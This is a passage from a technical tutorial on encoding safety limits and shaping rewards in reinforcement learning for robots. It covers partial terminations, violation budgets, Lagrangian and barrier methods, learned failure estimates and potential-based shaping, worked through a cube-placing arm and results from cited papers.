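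Small violations remained here too. The spacecraft never collided with the cube, but its arms pressed harder than the 20 N limit on 0.27% of steps, an average of about four steps per 1,500-step trial, mostly at first contact. When the cube tumbled much faster than in training, the success rate fell to 79.8%, and the spacecraft exceeded its tight limit on rotation more than a third of the time. All these results come from simulation, where contact forces are especially hard to model accurately.

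### Partial terminations for the arm

The arm has the same two-phase problem. Suppose its gripper may travel at up to 25 cm/s but should slow to 5 cm/s within 5 cm of the table. If the lower limit applied everywhere, normal travel would exceed it by up to 20 cm/s, and that would become the running maximum. Approaching the table at 8 cm/s would then give a $\delta$ of only 0.04 with a cap of 0.25. If the lower limit were a separate constraint that applied only near the table, and the largest recent excess there were 4 cm/s, the same approach would give about 0.19.

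| Limit | Where it applies | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force of 40 N | Everywhere | Terminal failure, because the cube may crack |
| Sustained motor torque | Everywhere | Partial termination, cap rising from 0.05 to 0.25; terminal failure after 20 steps in a row |
| Gripper speed of 25 cm/s | Everywhere | Partial termination, same cap |
| Gripper speed of 5 cm/s | Within 5 cm of the table | Partial termination, same cap, with its own running maximum |

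Under these rules, three steps at $\delta = 0.0625$ reduce the arm's expected return by about 18%. Twenty such steps would reduce it by about 72%, even if the episode continued.

Partial termination removes a share of the robot's expected reward, so it has little effect when that reward is close to zero. Solo-12 could earn reward at every step for following its speed command, so partial termination could penalize violations early in training. The arm earns nothing until it places the cube. While its estimated values are close to zero, it can strain its motors with almost no penalty, and the limits start to matter only once it begins to succeed. In simulation this does little harm and leaves the arm free to explore. From the first attempt, a real arm would need a separate layer of checks to protect its motors.

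## Keeping safety separate from reward: violation budgets and failure estimates

Terminal failures and partial terminations both discourage violations by taking away future reward. A designer can instead give each violation a *cost*, add up the costs separately from the rewards, and limit the total.

### Maximising return within a budget

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) states the problem in its usual form. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, the learner has to find

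$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The number $d$ is the *violation budget*. A robot with several limits can have a separate budget for each.

Suppose other cubes stand close to the mark, and the designer will tolerate one light touch on them for every two attempts. Each touch counts as one violation, so the budget is 0.5 violations per attempt. The reward is still +1 for success and doesn't depend on touches.

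The most common solution again gives the constrained quantity an adjustable weight. This weight, called a *Lagrange multiplier* and written $\lambda$, acts as a price for each unit of cost. The policy maximises $J_R - \lambda J_C$. After each batch of attempts, the program compares the measured cost with the budget and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

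The step size $\beta$ sets how fast the price moves. With $\beta$ at 0.02 and a starting price of zero, training might go like this:

| Batch | Touches per attempt | Above or below budget | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | +2.0 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 1.5 | +1.0 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.056 |

A shortcut that saves ten steps raises the discounted reward for a success from 0.55 to 0.61. If the shortcut involves one touch, it stops being worthwhile once the penalty for a touch reaches about 0.06. The designer only has to choose an acceptable rate of touches and doesn't have to work out this penalty.

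PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used version of this method, learns separate value functions for reward and cost. Changing the multiplier therefore doesn't make either estimate out of date, whereas changing a penalty inside the reward would.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that methods with multipliers kept costs within their limits more consistently than CPO, which builds the limit into each policy update. The comparison used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards. Neither approach guarantees that any single attempt is safe, and sampling errors can push even the average cost over its limit.

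### When an average is the wrong limit

A budget fits harm that adds up. Milosevic and colleagues give fuel and total exposure as examples. Wear on the gripper's pads is similar, since ten light scrapes do about the same damage whether they happen in one attempt or over ten. Motor heat also adds up, but only over periods too short for the motor to cool.

An average can also hide severe violations. Suppose the cost is the number of newtons by which the arm exceeds its 40 N force limit, and the budget is an average of 1 per attempt. An arm that presses with 41 N in every attempt meets this budget without cracking a cube. An arm that exceeds the limit only once in 100 attempts, by pressing with 140 N, also meets it, but each of those presses destroys a cube. If the arm works near people, many safe hours don't make up for breaking someone's wrist. The best policy will also use up its budget whenever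 violations bring more reward, so a designer should budget only for events they are prepared to see happen.

Some totals have to stay within a limit in every attempt. A robot that uses 60% of its battery in half of its attempts and needs 110% in the other half averages 85%, but it runs flat half the time. For a limit like this, the state has to include the running total.

### A budget that no fixed penalty can match

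A large enough finite penalty can make a robot avoid failure altogether where that is possible. Massiani and colleagues use a two-state example to show that this result doesn't extend to violation budgets above zero.

A robot in a safe state can stay there and earn nothing, or take a risky action that earns 1 and always leads to failure. The reward and the failure both come one step later, and the discount factor is 0.1, so each counts as 0.1. If the robot takes the risky action with probability $\theta$, its discounted risk is $0.1\,\theta$. If the budget for this risk is 0.01, the best policy takes the risky action one time in ten.

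Now suppose the designer replaces the budget with a fixed penalty $p$, which arrives one step after the failure and is therefore discounted twice. The policy's score becomes

$$0.1\,\theta - 0.01\,p\,\theta = 0.1\,\theta\,(1 - 0.1\,p)$$

| Penalty | Never takes the risk | One time in ten | Always takes the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | −0.001 | −0.01 |

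If the penalty is below 10, the robot scores highest by always taking the risk, and if it is above 10, by never taking it. At exactly 10, every policy gets the same score, including one that always fails, so we can't use the score to identify the right policy.

The calculation counts only the robot's first decision. A robot that stays in the safe state has to choose again at the next step, and including those later risks lowers the right probability to one in eleven. All policies still tie at a penalty of 10.

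Adjusting the multiplier during training does not remove the tie. The policy can swing between too much risk and too little as the multiplier moves around 10, so the average violation rate over training may meet the budget even if the final policy's rate does not. The designer should measure the final policy's violation rate on new attempts.

The example also shows that the best policy under a budget may have to act at random. If every placement required two touches on neighbouring cubes, the arm could meet its budget of 0.5 by placing the cube in a quarter of its attempts, chosen at random, and doing nothing in the rest. A designer who doesn't want this behaviour can change the layout or the budget.

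### Eleven constraints for seven walking robots

Designers of walking robots often had to tune ten or more reward terms against each other. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) kept only three terms, which rewarded the robot for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly. They turned eleven other requirements into constraints.

| Kind of limit | Quantities |
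|---|---|
| Share of time outside an allowed range | Joint angles, joint speeds, joint torques, contact by any part except the feet, body height and tilt, timing of footfalls |
| Average value | Body movement that nobody commanded, foot slip, foot clearance, maximum foot height, difference between left and right |

They used a *logarithmic barrier* instead of a multiplier. For each constraint, the objective gains a term

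$$\frac{1}{t}\log(d - J_C)$$

where $t$ controls the barrier's shape. The term hardly changes while the cost is far below its limit, and falls steeply as the cost approaches it. An untrained robot starts beyond many of its limits, where the logarithm is undefined. The program therefore raises each limit to just above the current cost and tightens it as the robot improves.

Kim and colleagues trained six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas in simulation, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. The only reward coefficient they retuned for each robot was the one on the torque term, which varied thirtyfold in addition to an automatic correction for mass. They also changed some limits to suit the robot's size, such as lowering the minimum foot clearance from 7 cm to 5 cm for smaller robots. Limits like this are easier to change than a coefficient, because a designer can choose a clearance by looking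 at the robot but has to train a policy to see what a coefficient does.

All seven robots met all their limits in simulation, and Raibo, one of the four-legged robots, still met them after Kim and colleagues doubled its torque or smoothness coefficient. In about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, the real Raibo's joints were outside their angle range 0.7% of the time, above their speed limits 0.1% and above their torque limits 0.2%, where up to 2.5% was allowed for each.

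These percentages are averages over 12 joints. A limit of 2.5% would allow one joint to be out of range 30% of the time if the others never left their range, so a designer worried about a weak knee should give that joint its own limit.

Using a barrier also replaced some reward tuning with barrier tuning. Kim and colleagues tried four alternative barrier settings, and two of them let uncommanded body movement exceed its limit by more than a quarter.

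### An energy budget for a small humanoid

Kim and colleagues avoided multipliers partly because multipliers often make training unstable. But in *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a multiplier gave the best combination of speed and stability among four constrained methods. They trained BRUCE, a humanoid 70 cm tall, ten times with each method, setting one budget for energy and another for differences between its left and right sides. A logarithmic barrier missed the energy budget at one strength. At ten times that strength, it met the budget but shortened the episodes.

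They also tried nine energy penalties in the reward, from 0.001 to 0.1. Small penalties didn't save enough energy, and large ones made the robot fall often. The energy budget for walking at 0.1 m/s was 60 J over 24 seconds, or 2.5 W. With the policy trained under this budget, BRUCE used less than half as much energy as with the penalty-trained policy, and about a sixth as much as with a conventional controller that plans its movements from a model.

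(The multiplier update printed in *ECO* has a minus sign where it needs a plus. As printed, it would make energy cheaper whenever the robot exceeded its budget.)

A budget in joules is easier to understand than a penalty coefficient, but Huang and colleagues had to try successive thresholds to find a workable value, which took about four hours per search. They also found that training became less stable as they added constraints, and suggest that a humanoid has less room to satisfy them than a four-legged robot. But Kim and colleagues trained Atlas, a humanoid, with eleven constraints in simulation, so the number of legs can't be the whole explanation.

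*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) limits abrupt movement at every step, with separate limits for the upper and lower body, and transfers the trained policy to a real Unitree G1 humanoid. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adapts the reward's coefficients to keep a robot within its thresholds while it learns, including on a real four-legged robot. According to that paper, no constrained method had yet guaranteed near-zero violations during learning.

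### Predicting the worst moment

Researchers have also applied budgets to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, which sets a separate budget for each kind of safety violation. According to *Physical AI*, SafeVLA reduced violations without lowering task success. *SafeDojo* (2026) also uses a budget, but trains the policy on attempts predicted by a learned model of the world, so the policy doesn't make its training mistakes on a real robot.

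*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) estimates how unsafe the worst future moment will be, instead of the total cost. It uses a safety margin $\ell$ that is positive in safe states and negative during a violation. For the arm, $\ell$ could be 40 N minus the contact force. If the margins over four steps are 30, 25, −5 and 35 N, their average is positive, at about 21 N, but the lowest is −5 N, so the arm exceeded its force limit.

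The learner estimates this lowest margin by bootstrapping. The target for an action $a$ in state $s$, followed by action $a'$ in state $s'$, is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\,\min\{\ell(s),\ Q(s',a')\}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a current margin of 25 N and an estimate of −5 N for the next step, the target is 0.25 − 4.95, or −4.7 N. The estimate therefore becomes negative one step before the violation, and further updates lower the estimates for earlier steps too.

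During training, the estimate determines what the policy learns. The policy learns only from the task reward when the estimate predicts safety, and learns only to choose safer actions when it predicts a violation. Once trained, the policy runs without the estimate.

Tayal and Nambi compared this method with SafeVLA on five simulated tasks, counting an attempt as successful only if the robot reached its goal without a violation. The gated method's success rate was 9 to 20 percentage points higher, and its violation costs were 21% to 74% lower. Those reductions average about 47%, although the paper reports 57%. On one task, in which a small wheeled robot drives through a cluttered room, they also tested using the same failure estimate as an ordinary penalty.

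| Method | Success without a violation | Violation cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA's budget | 34% | 14.6 |
| Failure estimate as a penalty | 33% | 7.8 |
| Failure estimate as a gate | 54% | 6.9 |

The failure estimate produces most of the reduction in cost, and the gate produces the improvement in success. Both findings come from a single task, and Tayal and Nambi repeated training with different random seeds only for their own method. That method's success rates ranged from 32% to 68%, so the robots still often failed or broke a limit.

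### Learning to arrive and survive from one bit

The gated method needs a safety margin at every step. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses only one bit of safety information, whether the attempt ended in failure.

They build on Scaling-CRL, a method that learns to reach goals without a hand-written reward. Given an action from a recorded attempt, a network learns to score a state that the robot reached later in that attempt higher than states from other attempts. The score indicates how likely the action is to lead to a given goal, and the policy learns to choose actions that score highly for its goal.

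This method gives misleading scores when attempts can end in failure, because it uses only the states before the failure and gives short attempts as much weight as long ones. Suppose a humanoid lunges at its goal and falls after 20 steps, and in another attempt walks to the goal and stays upright for 500 steps. If it passes through similar states in both attempts, lunging and walking get similar scores.

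Li and colleagues correct this with the *survival mass* $Z$, the share of the discounted future that comes before a failure. At a discount factor of 0.99, it is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%, for the lunge and more than 99% for the walk. The value of an action is then

$$Q = Z \times (\text{discounted share of surviving time spent at the goal})$$

The method, Safe-CRL, trains a small extra network to estimate $Z$. For each recorded action, the program draws a random number of steps, averaging 100. The label is 1 if the robot did not fail within that many steps, and 0 if it did. The policy then maximises the original score plus $\log Z$. The score is itself a logarithm, so adding $\log Z$ is equivalent to multiplying by $Z$, and the designer has no safety weight to tune. Safe-CRL also gives short attempts less weight when it trains the original score.

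If the time limit ends an attempt before the randomly chosen step, the program counts the robot as having survived. This avoids treating a truncation as a failure, but it can overestimate $Z$.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps. Two used simple vehicles, and the others used a four-legged Ant or a humanoid. Depending on the task, an attempt failed if the robot fell or entered a hazard. To make walking harder, they reduced the floor's friction and weakened the humanoid's motors. The table shows averages over five training runs for some of the tasks, listing Scaling-CRL first and Safe-CRL second.

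| Task | Steps at the goal | Steps survived | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, moving hazards | 2.2 → 2.4 | 465 → 550 | 74% → 80% |
| Ant, open floor | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Ant, cross-shaped maze | 216 → 314 | 426 → 785 | 56% → 46% |
| Humanoid, open floor | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 61% → 79% |
| Humanoid, large course with pitfalls | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |

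(The car gets a new goal whenever it reaches one, so it spends little time at any of them.)

Robots trained with Safe-CRL survived longer and spent more time at the goal than those trained with the older method in all 12 tasks. They reached the goal in more attempts in seven tasks. In the other five, all of which used the Ant, they reached it in fewer attempts but stayed longer when they did. Whether that is an improvement depends on the task, since a delivery robot that only has to arrive once might do better with the older method.

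Most of the gain came from $\log Z$. In a smaller experiment with the humanoid on an open floor, the time at the goal rose from 14 to 289 steps with $\log Z$ alone, to 28 with the change in weighting alone, and to 297 with both. The extra network added about 3% to the training time.

SAC-HER, a more conventional method for learning to reach goals, did much worse than Safe-CRL on the four tasks where Li and colleagues tried it. Neither baseline uses a violation budget, so these results show the harm of ignoring failure but not how Safe-CRL compares with a constrained method. Safe-CRL doesn't cover violations that leave the episode running, such as a light touch.

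### Choosing an encoding for each limit

A robot can use several of these methods at once, each for a different kind of limit. A separate failure estimate is worth the extra training mainly when the robot has to predict failures before they happen. It also needs examples from close to the limit, which are hard to collect if failures are very rare.

| Encoding | When it fits | What the designer sets | Main weakness | Use in the cube task |
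|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal failure | A single event is unacceptable | The failure test and the penalty | The robot learns little if it fails at almost every step | Contact force above 40 N |
| Partial termination | Many limits apply at every step, and a smaller violation is better than a larger one | The limits and their caps | Small violations can remain, and the effect is weak while expected reward is low | Motor torque and gripper speed |
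| Violation budget | Harm adds up, or a certain rate is tolerable | The cost of each violation and the allowed average | The average can hide rare, severe violations | Light touches on neighbouring cubes |
| Separate failure estimate | The robot must act well before the failure happens | A failure signal or safety margin, and how the policy uses the estimate | The estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar states | Pushes that could send the cube off the table |

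## Adding shaping rewards without changing which behaviour is best

Penalties, limits and budgets steer the arm away from unwanted behaviour, but they don't help it find its first success. Shaping rewards help by rewarding the arm for getting closer, but a carelessly designed one can teach it to collect that reward instead of completing the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a well-known example from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, repeatedly collecting the reward for progress without reaching the goal.

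### Rewarding changes in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer writes a potential function $\Phi$, which gives each state a score, usually higher for states closer to the goal. Each step then earns an extra

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the arm moves from a state with a potential of 0.5 to one with 0.6, it receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.094. Moving back gives it −0.105, so the arm gains nothing by going back and forth.

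The proof adds up these rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, with the usual discounting:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, leaving $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. In a task that never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero, so the first term disappears as long as the potential is bounded. The term $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on where the robot starts. Shaping then lowers every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

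Potential-based shaping also preserves the ranking of actions within each state. In the shaped task, the value of each action is its original value minus $\Phi(s)$, as *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) sets out, and $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action available in that state.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the existing one, can change the best policy in some task, so a designer who uses such a reward needs to know more about the task.

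A mistaken potential can therefore waste training time, but it can't make the wrong behaviour optimal. Popov and colleagues rewarded their robot arm for a brick's height, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. If they had used the same score as a potential, flipping the brick would have earned the arm no net reward.

### Why the potential must be zero at a termination

When an episode ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the return. Suppose the potential $\Phi$ scores the arm's progress from 0 to 100, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the arm exceeds its force limit on step 30 in a state with a potential of 90, this term adds $0.99^{30} \times 90$, or about 67, as a bonus for failing close to the goal. A success on step 60 with a potential of 100 adds only about 55, because it is discounted over more steps.

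| Outcome | Return without shaping | Shaped, potential kept at the ending | Shaped, potential of zero at the ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on step 60 | 0.55 | 45.3 | −9.45 |
| Crushed cube on step 30, penalty of 1 | −0.75 | 55.8 | −10.75 |
| Never finishing | 0 | −10 | −10 |

If the potential is kept at termination, crushing the cube has the highest return of the three outcomes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) fixes this by setting the potential to zero at every termination, whether success or failure. Each return in the last column is then exactly 10 lower than without shaping, so the order of the outcomes stays the same.

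Giving every ending the same non-zero potential can still change which behaviour is best. If success and failure both had a potential of 90, the arm would receive a bonus of 90 for ending the episode in any way, and the bonus would be worth more the sooner it came. Grześ's earlier proposal, to give no shaping reward on the final step, also fails because the arm then keeps the potential of the second-to-last state.

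The rule applies to a state only when the episode ends there. If the arm passes through the same state in the middle of another episode, the state keeps its usual potential.

### Time limits, partial terminations and jams

The next potential needs the same discount as the next value, and the zero at a termination is one case of this rule. The learner's value for a state in the shaped task is $V(s)-\Phi(s)$, so the next potential in the shaping reward cancels the one subtracted in the next state's value only if both have the same discount.

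| What happens on the step | Factor on the next potential |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step | $\gamma$ |
| Success, terminal failure or a real deadline | 0 |
| Time limit used only for training | $\gamma$ |
| Partial termination by a fraction $\delta$ | $\gamma(1-\delta)$ |
| Jam cleared by a fixed routine, with the value discounted by $\gamma^L$ | $\gamma^{L}$ |

The third row seems to contradict Grześ, who sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a fixed step limit. Zero is correct for a method that adds up the actual rewards and counts nothing after the limit. If such a method kept a potential of 90 at step 200, the arm would get a bonus of about 12 for being near the goal when time ran out.

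A learner that bootstraps at the time limit, as Towers and colleagues recommend, already subtracts the last state's potential through its value estimate. If the program also set that potential to zero in the shaping reward, the target would be about 89 too low. The program has to compute both the potential and the value estimate from the true last state, not from the start of the next episode.

Partial termination requires similar care. The usual code multiplies the whole reward by $1-\delta$, but the $-\Phi(s)$ term in the shaping reward must not be scaled. Scaling it too gives the robot a bonus of $\delta\,\Phi(s)$ for each violation, which is 0.2 when the potential is 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.25.

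### The large negative reward at the goal

Following the rule can make the reward for the final, successful step negative. Suppose the arm's potential is 99 just before it succeeds. The final step earns 1 for success and loses 99 in shaping, for a total of −98. The shaping loss removes all the potential the arm has gained along the way.

A fully trained learner still finishes immediately, because finishing now is worth −98, while waiting one step and then finishing is worth −0.99 + 0.99 × (−98), or −98.01. The difference is 0.01, the same as without shaping, where finishing now is worth 1 and finishing one step later is worth 0.99.

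However, the shaping reward misleads an untrained learner. If its value estimates all start at zero, waiting appears to be worth −0.99 and finishing −98, so the learner avoids the goal. Finishing looks better only after it has learned that every nearby state is worth about −98.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) derives a limit that prevents this. When the estimates start at zero and success is the only reward, every potential should be between zero and the reward for success. With a potential of 0.9 just before the end, the arm's last step earns 1 − 0.9 = +0.1, which is above the starting estimate of zero, so the step looks attractive from the start.

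The limit makes sense if the potential is a guess at the state's value. With a table of values and a standard way of choosing actions, shaping has the same effect as starting the table at $\Phi$ instead of zero. If the guess were perfect, the best action would have a shaped reward of zero and every other action a negative one. When crushing the cube carries no penalty, the arm's values are all between 0 and 1, so potentials of up to 100 were far too large.

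### Shifting the potential

Even a potential equal to the true values may not help if it doesn't suit the learner's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested such a potential in a 25-by-25 grid. A learner whose estimates all started at −1, or all at 1, did not settle on a good route within 100,000 steps, while one whose estimates started at 0.01 learned quickly and reliably.

A neural network's starting value estimates are hard to control, so one option is to shift the potential instead. Subtracting $b/(1-\gamma)$ from the potential of every non-terminal state adds $b$ to the reward on every step except the last. The terminal potentials are still zero, so the best policy doesn't change.

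In the version of the cube task with −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, lowering the potentials by 100 adds 1 to every step except the last, which cancels the penalty. The last step gains 100 instead, so its reward is 99. A success on the 60th step now returns 99 × 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55, which is the old return of −45 plus 100. The learner receives one bonus at the end instead of a penalty on every step, which may be easier to learn from.

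But the robot receives the +99 whenever an episode ends, including when it crushes the cube. The shift doesn't create the incentive to fail, but it makes that incentive visible from the first episode, and the designer still needs the failure penalty of about 100. Müller and Kudenko warn that the shift is less suitable for tasks where it matters which terminal state the robot reaches.

In their experiment on a grid with a reward only at the goal, only the shift that matched the starting estimates led to the best route within 250,000 steps. With a reward of −1 per step, runs with the recommended shift either learned very quickly or not at all. The program treated the time limit as a termination, so running out of time also earned a large bonus, and some learners kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off. Keeping the potential at the time limit and bootstrapping there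 would have removed that bonus.

They also trained neural networks on two standard control problems, with ten runs per setting. In Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole and earns +1 per step, shaping sped up learning when the shift was zero or negative. With a positive shift, the pole fell almost at once, as expected when every fall carries a large positive shaping reward. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill and gets −1 per step, a shift of 1 gave the best policies.

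### Rewards for distance

Most robot rewards use distance directly. Suppose the arm loses 1 on every step for each metre between the cube and its mark, and gets the usual +1 for success and −1 for crushing the cube. The cube starts 40 cm from its mark and moves steadily towards it. Succeeding on the 60th step returns about −9.6, which is worse than the −1.4 for crushing the cube on the first step.

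If the designer instead uses minus the distance as a potential and sets it to zero at termination, both returns are 0.4 higher than without shaping. The return is 0.95 for success and −0.6 for crushing the cube.

Replacing the distance penalty with a bonus for closeness causes the robot to hover near the goal instead, collecting the bonus at every step. A bonus given only once, for reaching a milestone, can't build up this way. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which uses language models to write and revise rewards, points out that such a bonus can still change which behaviour is best.

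### A comparison on a running humanoid

In the best direct comparison on a complex robot, from 2023, Jeon and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run using three versions of a reward. They wrote three scores, for an upright body, a height of 60 cm, and straight, symmetrical legs. One version added the scores to the reward at every step, another added the changes in them, and the third left them out. They ran the training ten times with each version.

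The robot learned to run whether it had potential-based shaping, direct shaping or no shaping. Without shaping, it ran with its legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. With potential-based shaping, the robot learned slightly faster and earned slightly more of the basic reward than in the other two cases. The variance in results between runs was 0.95 with potential-based shaping, 1.9 with direct shaping and 2.0 with no shaping.

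The larger benefit was easier tuning. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each score from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. When the scores were added directly, large weights made the robot pursue them at the expense of running. This was especially true of the score for an upright body, since a running body naturally leans and sways. Potential-based shaping was much less sensitive to the weights. With it, the robot also ran at an average height of 63.9 cm, while direct shaping held it at 59.6 cm, close to the hand-picked target.

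These results don't quite test the theorem, because Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping reward to make training more stable. The effect of this is easy to work out:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

Dropping the discount from the shaping term adds an ordinary reward of 1% of the potential at every step. For the humanoid's upright score, this is 500 times smaller than the tuned direct reward, which may be why the undiscounted version still behaved as the theory predicts. For the arm, the change is harmless only if the potential is small. At a potential of 90, hovering would earn an extra 0.9 per step, which would add up to far more than the +1 for success. At a potential of 0.9, hovering would earn an extra 0.009 per step, for a discounted total of 0.9 if the arm hovered forever, so finishing would still be slightly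 better.

### Learning the potential from a vision-language model

Writing a good potential takes knowledge of the task. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) get one from a model that can interpret images and text. The model sees two images of the robot at work and a short description of the goal, and picks the image closer to the goal. Müller and Kudenko then train a network to give preferred images higher scores. They scale the scores to between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, and use them as the potential, which they set to zero at terminal states.

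The tests used simulated robot arms that open doors, press buttons and switch on lights, and small models that run on a single graphics processor. Depending on the task, the models chose the right image in 48% to 75% of comparisons, while always choosing the same position would be right in 49.5%. One model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, whatever the images showed.

Shaping still sped up learning. In the five tasks where the answers were better than chance, average returns were higher than with the goal reward alone, and in the button task the method also beat a reward experts had written by hand. Using the learned scores directly as a reward interfered with learning in three of those five tasks. When the answers were no better than chance, potential-based shaping helped only slightly.

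Another test on the door task replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. When most answers were wrong, the arm learned more slowly at first than it did without shaping. It still learned to open the door eventually, even when every answer was wrong. Shaping clearly helped once about 60% of the answers were correct.

### Potentials that change during training

The potential in that method changes as the network learns, and the original proof assumes a fixed one. Bahrpeyma reviews when the guarantee survives. Suppose a state has a potential of 0.5 when the arm arrives, and an update raises it to 0.7 before the arm leaves. If the program credits 0.5 and then charges 0.7, the arm loses 0.2 for no reason. The terms cancel only if the program uses the same version for arriving in a state and for leaving it:

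$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

Here $k$ counts the steps, and $\Phi_k$ is the potential function used at step $k$. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this shaping leaves the best policies unchanged if the potentials are bounded and are zero at termination.

A potential that changes during training is harder to use with algorithms that reuse stored experience. If the program keeps the old shaping rewards, the learner trains on a mixture of rewards from many versions of the potential. If it recalculates only $\Phi(s')$, the terms no longer cancel. If it recalculates both $\Phi(s)$ and $\Phi(s')$, each version is a valid fixed potential, but every update to the potential changes the values that the learner is trying to estimate.

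Müller and Kudenko recalculate the stored rewards after each update and cite the 2012 theorem. Bahrpeyma argues that the theorem doesn't cover this, and that Müller and Kudenko's description doesn't make clear whether they recalculate both parts of the shaping reward. In their listing, they recalculate the whole shaping reward, which suggests that they do. If so, freezing the potential for the last part of training would make the original theorem apply again.

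Bahrpeyma distinguishes preserving the best policy from keeping training stable. The theorem guarantees only that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, and the review cites work in which such shaping made learning substantially worse.

Some useful bonuses, such as a curiosity bonus for seeing something new, aren't scores of states. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts these bonuses into potential-based form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) instead corrects the bonus at each step so that an action with a lower estimated task value can't rank above one with a higher estimate. The correction relies on the learner's value estimates, which are poor early in training.

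### When faster learning matters more

A designer may have good reason to give up the guarantee that shaping won't change which behaviour is best. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) point out that when only the goal earns a reward and the potential is zero at the end of every episode, all failed episodes from the same start have the same return, even if one almost reached the goal and another went nowhere.

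They therefore keep the potential at the end of an episode and train two learners on the same data. The first learner receives the shaped reward and chooses the actions during training. The second receives only the original reward, and the robot uses its policy after training. They prove that the second learner's policy converges to the optimal policy for the original reward, given enough data and an algorithm that can learn from another policy's actions.

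With the arm, the first learner could end up crushing the cube near the mark, which would fill the data with crushed cubes. A safer variant would keep the potential when an episode ends at a time limit and set it to zero when it ends in failure.

*Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint, 2021) describes a form of shaping that preserves where the robot ends up but not how it gets there. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step at the goal. Elsewhere it earns a smaller reward that grows as it advances along a rough plan. The paper tests this on a simulated arm that pushes a box across a table, with one movement in ten replaced by a random one. Some learners using this method succeeded consistently after about 300 attempts, but none did with potential-based shaping from the same plan or with no shaping.

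The smaller reward must be low enough that the robot gains more by going to the goal than by staying where it is. If the goal is 60 steps away and the discount factor is 0.99, going there is worth at least $0.99^{59}$, or about 0.55, times as much as being there already. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step at the goal, any reward below 0.55 per step elsewhere therefore meets this condition. This works only if the episode continues after success. If success ended the episode, the arm could collect more reward by hovering near the goal than by finishing the task.

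Another option is to fade the shaping reward to zero during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reviews some methods that do this. The final stage then uses the true reward, but the learner needs enough time in that stage to correct its value estimates.

### A potential for the arm

The arm can keep the guarantee, because its task has clear stages that a designer can score by hand.

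| Situation | Potential |
|---|---|
| Gripper on its way to the cube | 0 to 0.2, rising as the gap closes |
| Cube in the gripper | 0.3 to 0.6, rising as the cube nears the mark |
| Cube at rest on the mark, still in the gripper | 0.7 |
| Cube on the mark and released | 0.8, plus 0.01 for each step it has stayed in place |
| Success or terminal failure | 0 |

The final step of a success earns 1 − 0.89, or +0.11. If the cube slips from a state with a potential of 0.5 to one with 0.2, the arm loses about 0.3 and earns most of it back by picking the cube up again. The potential has to rise when the gripper releases the cube, or the learner would at first avoid letting go.

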